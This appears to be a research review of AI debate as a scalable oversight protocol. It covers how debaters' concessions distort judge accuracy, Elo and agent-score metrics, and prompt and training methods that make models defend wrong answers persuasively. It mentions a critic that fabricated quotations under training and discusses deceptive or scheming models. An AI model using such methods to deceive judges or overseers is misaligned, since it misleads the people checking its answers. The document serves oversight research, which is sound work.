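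Reluctance seems to depend on the model and the task. Claude 3 Opus often refused in the coding pilots, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always promoted a conspiracy theory when asked. Researchers still take precautions. In 2026, for example, Carro and colleagues required Claude Opus 4.5 to take a fixed stance.

### The same model with and without honesty training

Costello and colleagues came close to testing unwillingness directly by running the conspiracy experiment on both the standard GPT-4o and the version without safeguards. Each version argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and the version without safeguards raised it by 13.6, but the difference was not statistically significant.

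This does not rule out honesty training as a cause of weak debating. The standard version was already willing to promote conspiracy theories, so the extra training had little reluctance to remove. That training also targeted refusals of harmful requests, which are only partly related to honesty. Neither version faced an opponent, as it would in a debate.

When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief in the theory by just 4.6 points. In about 15% of conversations it did not argue for the theory, often arguing against it instead. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as it was without the instruction. Honesty can therefore weaken a debater arguing for an answer it thinks is wrong, even if the debater concedes nothing, because it limits what the debater can say. But this experiment used an instruction,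 and training may work differently.

A cleaner experiment would take two versions of one model, with and without honesty training, and have them debate the same questions against the same opponent and judge. The questions should be ones that both versions answer correctly when asked directly, so that the model knows which answer is wrong. Both versions should defend the right answers as well as the wrong ones, because removing honesty training could change a model's general skill. If *w* is the share of debates a version wins with the wrong answer, and *r* is the share it wins with the right answer, the effect of honesty training on dishonest play is

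(*w* without training − *w* with training) − (*r* without training − *r* with training).

Suppose removing honesty training raised a model's win rate from 25% to 40% when it argued for wrong answers, and from 75% to 78% when it argued for right ones. The effect specific to wrong answers would be 15 − 3 = 12 percentage points. An effect close to zero would suggest that unwillingness was not the main problem. Researchers could then have a stronger model without honesty training, or a skilled human debater, argue for the same wrong answers. If they won more often, the original model lacked skill. If they also lost, there was probably no good case for those answers.

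## How concessions change the measured benefit of debate

A short calculation gives the size of the error that concessions cause. Suppose the dishonest debater concedes with probability *c*, and the judge always picks the correct answer when it does. In the other debates, the dishonest debater is committed and the judge is right with probability *a*. Judge accuracy is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a* = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*).

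Researchers want to know *a*, the accuracy against a debater that tries to win. The figure they measure is higher by *c*(1 − *a*).

### Gains over the naive baseline

The judge sees no arguments in the naive baseline, so concessions can't affect it. The whole accuracy gain from concessions, *c*(1 − *a*), therefore looks like a benefit of debate, and this apparent benefit grows with every extra concession unless *a* is 1. Suppose that debate doesn't help the judge against a dishonest debater who doesn't concede, and that the judge is right half the time with or without it. If the dishonest debater concedes in 30% of debates, accuracy rises to 65%, and debate seems to add 15 percentage points.

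Khan and colleagues also report the "performance gap recovered", which divides the gain over the naive baseline by the gain the judge would get from reading the story. Concessions raise this figure more than they raise accuracy. If the naive judge scores 50% and the judge with the story scores 90%, a debate accuracy of 70% recovers half of the gap. Adding concessions in 30% of debates raises accuracy to 79%, which recovers 72.5% of the gap.

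The calculation is probably wrong to treat the conceded questions as typical. Debaters concede more often when the wrong answer is hard to defend, and the judge would have got many of those questions right anyway. If the judge would have scored 95% on them against a committed debater, concessions in 30% of debates raise the judge's overall accuracy by only 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5 percentage points. A researcher could measure the effect by rerunning the conceded questions with a debater that doesn't give up. Discarding the conceded debates is easier but introduces a different bias, because it leaves the questions whose wrong answers are easiest to defend.

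Hedging and vagueness also raise judge accuracy, but they do so by raising *a*. Counting concessions will not reveal that part of the error.

### Debate's lead over consultancy

Consultancy has concessions too, so their effect on the comparison between the two protocols is less obvious. Let *p* be the probability that the judge accepts a consultant who defends the correct answer, and *q* the probability that the judge rejects a committed consultant who defends the wrong one. Half of the consultants defend each answer. If those with the wrong answer concede with the same probability *c*, accuracy is

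*p*/2 + [*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*]/2.

Subtracting this from debate accuracy gives debate's lead. As *c* rises, the lead changes at the rate

(1 − *a*) − (1 − *q*)/2.

A concession helps only if the judge would otherwise have been wrong. With a committed opponent, the judge is wrong with probability 1 − *a* in a debate and 1 − *q* in a consultancy with a wrong consultant. Every debate has a dishonest side but only half of the consultancies do, so the second probability is halved. As concessions become more common, debate's lead over consultancy therefore changes at the rate (1 − *a*) − (1 − *q*)/2, growing if the rate is positive and shrinking if it is negative.

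The table shows two cases with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

| | No concessions | Concessions in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy accuracy | 70% | 77.5% |
| Debate accuracy if *a* = 0.7 | 70% | 79% |
| Debate's lead if *a* = 0.7 | 0 points | 1.5 points |
| Debate accuracy if *a* = 0.8 | 80% | 86% |
| Debate's lead if *a* = 0.8 | 10 points | 8.5 points |

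In the first case, concessions create a lead where there was none. In the second, they hide part of a real one. Rearranging the formula shows why:

measured lead = (1 − *c*) × (lead without concessions) + *c* × (1 − *p*)/2.

If every dishonest debater and consultant conceded, debate accuracy would be 100%, and consultancy would fall short only because judges sometimes disbelieve truthful consultants. With *p* = 0.9, that shortfall is 5 points. Concessions therefore move debate's measured lead towards 5 points, whether the true lead is larger or smaller, and this figure does not depend on how well either protocol handles lies. Concessions can also reverse the ranking. With *a* = 0.68, debate is 2 points less accurate than consultancy without concessions, but at *c* = 0.3 its measured accuracy is 0.1 points higher.

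All of this assumes that models concede equally often in both protocols. If the rates are *c*₁ in debate and *c*₂ in consultancy, the lead becomes

*a* + *c*₁(1 − *a*) − (*p* + *q*)/2 − *c*₂(1 − *q*)/2.

In the first case, where the true lead is zero, debate appears 9 points better if debaters concede in 30% of debates and consultants never concede. If only the consultants concede, debate appears 7.5 points worse. A difference between the two rates can therefore distort the measured lead much more than a high rate in both.

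Some evidence suggests that concession rates do differ between debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues found concessions especially hard to remove from consultancy. After they changed the consultant's prompt, it conceded on another 3% of questions. With *q* = 0.5, these concessions would add only 0.75 points to consultancy accuracy, making debate look slightly worse by comparison. Having debaters revise their drafts after criticism also produced more concessions, because the critic sometimes asked the dishonest side for improvements it couldn't make. Comparing a debater that used this method with a consultant that didn't would therefore mix the effect of debate with the effect of revision. Carro and colleagues sensibly imposed their fixed-stance rule on both debaters and consultants.

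### Choosing debaters by win rate

Khan and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model concedes whenever it is arguing for the wrong answer and judge accuracy is therefore 100%. But the protocol is useless when neither people nor the model knows the correct answers, which is the situation debate is meant for.

A milder version of this problem occurred when researchers gave the dishonest debater its own prompt, with tips on how to deceive. Accuracy improved, but they found that the debater was usually just admitting that it was defending the incorrect answer. The improvement therefore did not show that debate could withstand a more skilful liar, and choosing prompts by accuracy alone would have meant keeping the worse one.

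Their advice is to improve debaters by maximising Elo rating and to leave judge accuracy as something to measure afterwards. Each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping answers in between, and the rating depends on the average win rate over both assignments. It requires no knowledge of which answers are correct. For two debaters with ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first one's expected win rate is

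1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Concessions lower a debater's Elo rating but raise judge accuracy. Suppose a debater beats an equally skilled opponent 70% of the time with the correct answer and 30% of the time with the wrong one. Its average win rate is 50%, so the two have equal ratings. If it starts conceding in 30% of the debates where it has the wrong answer, its win rate with the wrong answer drops to 21% and its average falls to 45.5%, which puts it about 31 Elo points below its opponent. When it debates a copy of itself, the same concessions raise judge accuracy from 70% to 79%.

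The same reasoning applies to consultants, for whom Khan and colleagues recommend maximising the win rate. A consultant with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.6 gives an accuracy of 70%, and so does one with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, but the first persuades the judge in 60% of consultancies and the second in 70%. The accuracies are equal because the second consultant is more persuasive both when it argues for the truth and when it lies, and the two effects on accuracy cancel out.

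Elo is a good way to choose between debaters, but it is a relative measure and doesn't show whether the winner is good enough. If every candidate concedes equally often, their ratings won't show how often that is. A debater can also raise its average by defending correct answers very well while still conceding often when assigned wrong ones. Researchers would need to report win rates for correct and incorrect assignments separately, along with the number of concessions.

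### The agent score difference

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure even for comparing protocols. It describes a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses which answer to defend and the judge always believes it. Current models usually choose correctly; on a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore have very high judge accuracy without anyone checking the model's answers.

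Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The researchers run the protocol once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. If *p*ₜ is the probability the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and *p*ᶠ is the probability the judge gives the false answer in the second, then

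agent score difference = log *p*ₜ − log *p*ᶠ.

If a judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. The probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from different runs. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes the model whichever answer it defends. When two copies of a model debate by writing simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, so the measure is equivalent to scoring the judge.

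This solves the problem of honest models choosing the right side, but not the problem of them arguing badly for the wrong side, because a weak lie lowers *p*ᶠ. Suppose that the lying model in the example concedes in 30% of runs, and that the judge gives its answer a probability of 1% in those runs. The average difference rises from 0.29 to about 1.5, even though the protocol hasn't improved and a committed liar would still persuade the judge as often as before.

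Logarithms exaggerate the effect because they become infinite if the judge's probability reaches zero. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues avoid this in practice by using Brier scores, which are based on squared errors. Their formula simplifies to 2(*p*ₜ − *p*ᶠ), which rises from 0.4 to about 0.75 in the same example. When both runs are weighted equally, this equals four times the average probability the judge gives the correct answer, minus 2. It therefore has the same distortion as accuracy in an evenly split consultancy, on a different scale.

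In a small demonstration, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several protocols on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The range for debate and consultancy covers different numbers of turns and speaking orders.

| Protocol | Agent score difference (Brier version) |
|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The low consultancy scores are reassuring in one way, because they suggest that consultants could often persuade this judge of a wrong answer. Debate's advantage over the judge alone is much smaller than its advantage over consultancy. For the best version of debate, it corresponds to an increase from about 81% to 86% in the average probability of the right answer. A debate that gave the judge no help against committed liars would produce the same increase if the dishonest debater conceded about a quarter of the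 time.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on models simulating misaligned behaviour "reasonably well". They also suggest looking at a protocol's worst scores instead of its average, since a single harmful action by a very capable system could be catastrophic. This would help with occasional concessions, because conceded questions have the best scores and would drop out of the comparison, but not if the model argued weakly on every question.

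### Is a concession a real benefit?

A concession is honest, and debate is supposed to produce honest answers, so concessions don't necessarily make the measurement wrong. If a developer only wants to supervise the model in the experiment, and that model will behave the same way in use, the measured accuracy fairly describes how accurate the judge will be.

A developer may not need debate if the debaters always concede when they think their assigned answer is wrong. Suppose two copies of a model do this and the judge believes them. The dishonest debater concedes on questions the model understands, so the judge gets those right, but the honest debater concedes on questions the model has misunderstood, so the judge gets those wrong. The judge's accuracy then equals the model's own, and the judge could have got the same result by asking the model.

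Fabien Roger made a similar point in the online discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Roger sees open consultancy, in which a single model argues for the answer it prefers, as a way to extract what the model believes rather than to catch its mistakes.

A concession therefore helps only if the model is right about the answer. Elasky and colleagues tested a similar setup, in which the critic never had to defend a position it rejected. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judges scored within about 3 points of the critic at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so they had in effect adopted its opinion. When the critic was wrong, it had usually endorsed an incorrect solution rather than invented a fault in a correct one. Such endorsements are sincere, but they lead the judge to reward a wrong answer.

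The model must also report its actual assessment, and training can stop it from doing so. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws. The critic often conceded early in training, but conceding lowered its reward, and it rarely conceded late in training. A second prompt, which asked for the strongest case against the solution, led to the same behaviour. With a weaker judge, the critic even made up quotations from the solution it was attacking. The paper gives no concession rates, but these qualitative observations suggest that *c* can change greatly while the protocol stays the same. Accuracy measured at the start of training would have included the benefit of concessions that later became rare.

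Rewards can also push a model towards the truth. When Kenton and colleagues told the model solving the problems to give wrong answers, it did so clumsily at first and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Later in training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, probably because that was the easier way to win. Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) relies on a similar hope that even a scheming model can safely choose its own side if developers train it to be as convincing as possible. In the later discussion, Roger said this could be tested by training such a model and checking whether it argues for what it believes or for whatever is easiest to defend.

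## Choosing questions and prompts that reduce concessions

With little effort, researchers can get fewer concessions from a safety-trained debater by choosing questions whose wrong answers it can defend and by wording its instructions carefully. Khan and colleagues did both, and the choice of questions seems to have mattered more. None of their prompts solved the problem on MMLU's exam questions or on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

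### Stories and proofs

A debater defending a wrong answer about a long story can mislead the judge with genuine but selective quotes. In mathematics, the debater has to write at least one line itself that is false or doesn't follow from the lines before it, because no valid argument leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

For example, the whole numbers from 0 to 5 can be added as on a clock face, with the count returning to 0 after 5. The order of a number in this system is the smallest number of copies of it that add up to 0. The order of 4 is 3, because 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, which is two turns of the clock. A debater defending 6 as the order of 4 might claim that every number except 0 has order 6, because the system has six members. Its opponent can refute this with one line of addition.

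Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY partly because its stories contain quotes that seem to support the best distractor, so models rarely refuse to argue for it. The stories are also long enough to supply material for three rounds of debate, and researchers can use annotators' ratings to drop questions without a clear answer. Honesty training may increase the difference between stories and proofs because, for a model, picking a misleading quote is probably less like lying than writing a false equation.

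Khan and colleagues call self-defeating behaviour on QuALITY rare, but they also write in the same paper that their debaters often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. They most likely mean that concessions were rare compared with those on MMLU, and only after a lot of work on the prompts.

### Picking a wrong answer worth defending

QuALITY's question writers were encouraged to make their wrong options tempting, and Khan and colleagues kept only the most tempting one for each question. They also required every annotator who worked without a time limit to rate the question as answerable and unambiguous. For the experiments with human judges, they read each question with its two remaining answers to check that they made sense together. They could not reuse a story with the same judges, which left 200 usable questions.

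An earlier experiment had a stricter rule for choosing the wrong answer. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people wrote arguments for and against answers to questions from a draft of QuALITY. A wrong option qualified if at least three out of five hurried readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the people who read the whole passage had voted it the best distractor. The researchers discarded any question without such an option.

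Some experiments don't use the best distractor as the wrong answer. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used the option listed after the correct one in its debates on QuALITY's HARD questions. If the options are in random order, this is the best distractor only about a third of the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and Mester's project both chose wrong options at random for multiple-choice questions. Random choice represents the dataset's wrong answers more fairly, but it also gives debaters more hopeless positions to defend. Khan and colleagues report that best distractors help, but they don't give concession rates for best distractors and other options on the same questions, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

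Most datasets have no ratings of wrong answers, and many have no wrong answers at all. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had to invent wrong answers for their school mathematics problems. According to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), another version of their paper, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest, evaluate and refine alternative solutions. They told it in the prompt that the wrong solutions had to be as plausible as possible, "as otherwise the test would be too easy". *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* instead used solutions that models had generated for problems of the same kind. One advantage of genuine mistakes over invented ones is that a model has already produced working that leads to them.

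In 2026, Carro and colleagues wrote their false statements by hand, basing each on a true statement from a reliable source and keeping the length and detail similar. One true statement is that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, released a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy. The false version is that it never generated any plasma. A debater that knows the facts can't defend the false version by selective quotation and has to deny the facts.

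Claude Opus 4.5 defended a falsehood in at least one debate, about whether the United States had restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One copy of the model described Concorde's commercial service, while the other argued that no such market had existed, saying "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A single debate is weak evidence, but it suggests that newer models may not need an ambiguous story to defend a falsehood.

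In all of these experiments, the researchers choose the falsehood. A real liar could look for the false answer that was easiest to defend to a particular judge, as the search algorithm did in the 2018 digit experiment by trying all nine wrong digits. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed statements test average cases rather than the worst ones. A best distractor is closer to the worst case than a random option, but it is only the best of three, and people chose it without trying to argue for it.

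### Wording the instructions

Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same prompt apart from the answers, partly because a debater is more likely to defeat itself if its prompt mentions deception or a wrong answer. They had three other reasons:

- Different prompts can cause small differences in behaviour that tell the judge which side is lying.
- If researchers later train the debaters by rewarding them for convincing the judge, the copies should work from identical prompts.
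- When nobody knows the right answer, nobody knows which debater should receive the liar's prompt.

The prompt also asked the debater to restate its position before it began. The researchers wrote the reply for it, as though the model had already promised to argue for its assigned answer. This promise was in the model's context when it read the story and wrote its argument. Consultants had to restate their side in the private scratchpad at the start of every round and say why it was important not to concede.

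Khan and colleagues tested three parts of the debater's prompt in small tournaments on 291 questions. They started with a prompt without them, then added them one at a time. The supplied promise clearly improved Claude 2.1's Elo rating by reducing concessions. A description of how the judge would score the debate helped Claude 2.1 slightly but didn't help GPT-4-Turbo. Step-by-step advice for the scratchpad helped both models and gave GPT-4-Turbo its largest improvement.

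Khan and colleagues also changed the prompts for revising drafts after criticism, a step that had produced extra concessions. In the revision request, they repeated the assigned answer, told the debater not to concede, and allowed it to ignore any criticism that would damage its case. They told the critic to help the debater keep arguing for its side and, if the story contained no supporting quotes, to suggest an argument that didn't need any.

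These measures reduced concessions but did not eliminate them. After minor edits to the consultancy prompts, the models sometimes conceded on another 2% to 3% of all questions. Some of this may be chance, since the models' answers vary between runs. If about 5% of 300 questions produced concessions, two independent runs of the same prompt would typically differ by nearly 2 percentage points, so a researcher who tests each of two wordings only once could easily choose the one that produces more concessions.

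Khan and colleagues first developed prompts on Claude 2 and found that some improvements did not transfer to GPT-4-Turbo, so they began testing every change on both models. They also recommend that researchers judge debates themselves without knowing the answers, which they found to be a quick way to notice concessions.

Their prompts for consultants, and for debaters whose judge could ask questions, included the line "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". This comes close to the hints of deception that Khan and colleagues advise against, although it went to both sides and did not reveal which answer was wrong. The same line might have made Claude 3 Opus refuse, since that model refused in the coding pilots whenever a prompt suggested lying.

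Carro and colleagues (2026) also called winning the primary objective in their prompts, but didn't mention honesty. They forbade the debater to concede or abandon its statement, and repeated the statement and the ban in every round. They told both debaters, in the same words, to keep to their assigned general stance "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge", which implies that the stance may be false without stating that it is.

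### Asking for a student's mistake

A small student project had more success with mathematics by changing the task. In *AI Debate Stability*, Sorkin (2024) tried to repeat Khan and colleagues' experiment on MMLU's abstract algebra questions, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but this failed for several reasons. GPT-4 always chose the right option when it judged, while GPT-3.5 could neither solve the harder problems nor judge arguments about them. Even on problems it could solve, GPT-3.5 did worse after reading the debaters' arguments. Replacing "think about" with "think thoroughly through" in GPT-3.5's instructions cut its score from seven out of eight to two.

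The debaters also defeated themselves, which made the judge's task trivial. With ordinary prompts, GPT-4 did this by default, even when told to keep to its assigned answer. Sorkin spent the rest of the four-week project on this problem and arrived at a sequence of four requests:

1. Answer the question as well as possible.

2. Given the question and an incorrect answer, list the mistakes that could have led to it.

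3. Choose one of these mistakes and describe in detail what must have happened.

4. Write out a complete incorrect solution based on that mistake, in the way a confident student would.

In the example about clock arithmetic, the model would first find that the order of 4 is 3. If asked how a student might get 6, it might suggest that the student had confused the order of a number with the size of the whole system. It would then write a short solution that made this mistake, without expressing doubt.

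Sorkin reports that the sequence almost completely eliminated self-defeating behaviour on the abstract algebra questions. This is surprising given Khan and colleagues' advice, because the second request tells the model that the answer is incorrect. The sequence probably works because the model no longer has to deceive anybody. Explaining how a student went wrong is an ordinary task for a teacher, and the person asking already knows the solution is false. The deception happens only when the researcher shows the solution to a judge.

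The sequence may make GPT-4 more able to argue for wrong answers, as well as more willing. GPT-4 first finds a plausible error and then builds a false proof around it, so it no longer has to invent the whole proof in one attempt. We therefore can't tell from Sorkin's result whether GPT-4 had been unwilling or unable to argue for wrong answers. The NYU team had tried something similar by giving debaters doctored execution traces, but this helped only slightly.

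The evidence is also thin. Sorkin judged success by reading the solutions and never used them in full debates. In the second round, the debater would have to defend the student's mistake against an opponent who had just pointed it out, and its reluctance might return. A solution can also be unconvincing even if it doesn't admit the error, and no judge tested whether these were convincing.

The sequence makes sense only for the wrong answer, so the two debaters would need different prompts. One argument might then read like a student's homework and the other like a debate speech, and a judge who saw enough examples could learn to recognise the liar by style. The NYU team had the same fear when separate prompts changed their debaters' formatting. A possible solution is to ask both debaters what reasoning could lead a confident student to their assigned answer, without calling either answer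 incorrect. Nobody has shown that this would prevent concessions.

### Are the chosen questions typical?

An experiment that uses only questions with a plausible wrong answer measures judges' accuracy on those questions, not on all the questions in a field. Suppose that only 40% of the questions in some field have a wrong answer worth defending, and that judges are right on 75% of these and 95% of the rest. Their accuracy would be 87% across the field but 75% in the restricted experiment. The lower figure is arguably more useful for safety, because it covers the questions on which a liar has a chance of winning.

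Khan and colleagues' other filters have the opposite effect, because they select questions whose answers are clear to anyone who reads the whole story. This suits debate, since the text contains the evidence for the correct answer and the honest debater only has to show it to the judge. Even so, 26% of the judges' errors in debates involved a correct answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotes. Such cases may be more common outside the dataset, where nobody has removed the ambiguous questions.

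*FindTheFlaws* (2025) notes that debate studies have relied mainly on QuALITY, and argues that common test tasks in scalable oversight may not represent the difficult problems people will need help with. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* supports this concern with experiments on nine tasks of 128 questions each. Judges did better with debate than by answering directly when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. On the other tasks, including mathematics and logic, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage.

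Concessions can't explain that disappointing result, because they would have made debate look better. If debaters did concede on the mathematics questions, debate's true advantage there was even smaller than measured. A researcher who uses only QuALITY avoids most concessions but learns little about these tasks.

### Fluent arguments without full effort

A debater can still argue below its ability even if a prompt removes every concession. Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments on subjective questions hint at this. Models that were not allowed to concede were still less persuasive when they argued against their own beliefs, though the judge's views may explain the difference.

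Khan and colleagues' prompt tests give a clearer reason for doubt. GPT-4-Turbo gained little from the supplied promise, which worked mainly by preventing concessions, but much more from better advice on planning its arguments. It had evidently been arguing below its ability for reasons other than concessions. Elo ratings combine results from arguing for correct and incorrect answers, so the improvement may have come partly or even mostly from better arguments for the correct answer.

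Researchers can also look for a stronger argument for the same wrong answer, for example by sampling several drafts and keeping the most persuasive. This is a more demanding test than counting concessions. If judges believe the new argument more often, the original debater did not make the best case available.

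## Selecting and training debaters to be persuasive on either side

A debater almost always loses if it concedes. Researchers who select or train debaters for winning should therefore get fewer concessions, without writing a rule against them or knowing which answers are correct. They should also get better arguments from debaters that never concede but argue below their ability. This only works if the model sometimes defends the wrong answer with full commitment, because researchers can't select or reward an argument that the model never writes.

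### Choosing among drafts

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N drafts of an argument and a second model, called the preference model, picks the most persuasive. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the preference model, which, like the judge, could not read the story. It read each draft alongside a stand-in reply from the opponent: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The researchers kept the draft that led it to assign the highest probability to the debater's answer.

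Best-of-N works well against occasional concessions. Suppose a model concedes in 30% of its drafts on every question, and the preference model always prefers a draft that doesn't concede. Choosing from four drafts would reduce concessions to 0.3⁴, or 0.8% of debates. If the model instead always conceded on 30% of the questions and never on the rest, its average would be the same, but best-of-N would change nothing. Real models probably fall between these extremes. If a model concedes in 90% of its drafts on a difficult question, even choosing from 16 drafts will produce a concession about 19% of the time.

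Another weakness is that the stand-in reply contains no counterargument, so the preference model's scores don't account for how easily the real opponent could refute each draft in that round. A bold lie may therefore score higher than a more careful one that would survive the debate.

### Rewarding the judge's confidence

Training changes the model itself, so what it learns on one question can affect how it argues on another. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a reward for self-play, in which one model argues both sides and learns from both. The judge calculates a score, called a logit, for each answer. A debater's reward is the score for its own answer minus the score for its opponent's. If *P* is the probability that the judge gives the debater's answer, and there are only two answers, this difference equals

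log(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

Suppose that conceding leaves the debater's answer with a probability of 1%, while a decent bluff leaves it with 20%. The debater loses either way, but its self-play reward is −4.6 for conceding and −1.4 for bluffing, so it has a reason to keep arguing even when its answer is nearly hopeless. A reward based only on wins and losses would be the same in both cases.

### Khan and colleagues' tournament

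Khan and colleagues ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, with models much weaker than today's. They built 20 debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. The debaters differed in how many drafts they chose from, up to 32, and some also revised their arguments after criticism.

The researchers used a Swiss tournament, a format common in chess that pairs players of similar strength, because having every debater face every other would have been expensive. Over four rounds, each pair debated both sides of 291 questions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates.

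The researchers then calculated two Elo ratings for each debater in addition to its overall rating, one for arguing for correct answers (*E*ᶜ) and one for arguing for incorrect answers (*E*ⁱ). If a debater faces a copy of itself, these ratings predict a judge accuracy of

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ⁱ − *E*ᶜ)/400)).

A gap of 200 points, for example, predicts an accuracy of 76%.

Models were more persuasive when they argued for correct answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When each debater faced a copy of itself on 400 other questions, judge accuracy also rose with the debater's overall rating. The same trend appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges.

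Differences in how often the debaters conceded can't explain this trend, because those differences would have made accuracy fall as ratings rose. But the trend doesn't show that the best debaters defended wrong answers well. If a debater conceded just as often but argued better for correct answers, both its rating and judge accuracy would go up. Khan and colleagues don't report how often each of the 20 debaters conceded.

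The human judges' errors may help explain why the honest side gained more. Judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, and in 67% of those errors the honest debater had made poor use of the evidence. Often the story contained a quote that would have settled the question, but the honest debater didn't use it. Stronger debaters used more verified quotes, and they may be more likely to find the decisive passage, which usually exists only for the correct answer.

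The trend was weaker when the drafts were chosen by GPT-4-Base, which lacks the later training that makes a chat assistant, instead of GPT-4-Turbo. Part of the benefit therefore came from using the same model to choose the drafts and judge the debates, which would be harder for a developer to do with human judges.

### Results with human and model judges

For the main comparison, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 as both debater and consultant:

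| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |

The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a test phase. To avoid using the correct answers, they selected judges by how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their decisions. The judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions in the final test of debate and consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant both when judges read a finished transcript (*p* = 0.001) and when they could ask the models questions (*p* = 0.048). Asking questions did not make debate judges more accurate.

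The human judges were also less accurate when the debaters were weaker, though those debates used different questions. Khan and colleagues tested Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16, which had overall ratings of 79 and −60, compared with 141 for the GPT-4-Turbo debater. The two weaker models produced very similar results despite the large difference in their ratings, so what persuades a model judge may differ from what persuades a person.

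### Why better consultants lowered accuracy

In consultancy, best-of-N had the opposite effect and made the model judge less accurate. Choosing from more drafts helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one.

Khan and colleagues suggest that selecting the best draft helps more on the incorrect side because of RLHF. Models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones, so they have more room to improve on the incorrect ones. A consultant that writes many drafts is also more likely to try deceptive approaches that it would rarely use in a single attempt. The scores of GPT-4-Turbo's drafts as a debater are consistent with this explanation. They varied more among 16 drafts for a wrong answer than among 16 for a right one, so choosing the best draft had more effect on the wrong side.

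A simple limit on how much truthful consultants can improve may explain much of the pattern, however. With *p* and *q* again standing for the chances that the judge accepts a truthful consultant and rejects a lying one,

win rate = (*p* + 1 − *q*)/2 and accuracy = (*p* + *q*)/2.

If *p* is already close to 1, a consultant can noticeably raise its win rate only by lowering *q*, which also lowers accuracy. This would happen to any consultant that faced an overly trusting judge, whether or not the consultant had gone through RLHF.

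Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that the judge in this experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A 90% win rate and the reported accuracy of 54% together imply that the judge believed about 94% of truthful consultants and 86% of lying ones. This estimate is rough because the two figures may come from different sets of questions, but it suggests that truthful consultants had little room to improve.

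Even if the RLHF explanation is right, it is still unclear what would happen in debate with a model trained to lie well. The debaters had gone through RLHF too, and had more room to improve when arguing for wrong answers. Yet the honest side gained more from optimisation in debate, which is encouraging for debate as a method. This was presumably because the honest side could reply and the judge could compare the two cases.

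But Khan and colleagues only selected from a few drafts by models that had learned to be honest. A tactic that a debater uses once in a thousand attempts will rarely appear in 16 drafts, but training could make it routine. Training would also improve the honest debater, and nobody can tell from a best-of-N experiment which side would gain more. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

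### Reinforcement learning with Claude 2

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* used the self-play reward to train Claude 2 on 1,586 QuALITY questions. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models at Anthropic had struggled to respond to each other over several rounds. Radhakrishnan at first also gave the debaters a second reward from a preference model, but later found that the judge's scores alone produced similar results.

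The debater's Elo rating generally rose during training, and best-of-N raised it further. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them. The debater seemed to be learning to find the best evidence and arguments for whichever answer it was defending.

Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, by showing it debates and the correct answers. On 500 questions kept out of training, the results were as follows:

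| Training step | Judge who read the arguments | Judge who saw only the question and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge's lead over one that saw no arguments grew from 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points, so the debates were helping it more. Each row averages over the whole set of debaters, from weak to strong, and only the judge changes between rows. The improvement from 73.1% to 77.7% therefore measures the effect of training the judge, and doesn't show that better debaters made it more accurate.

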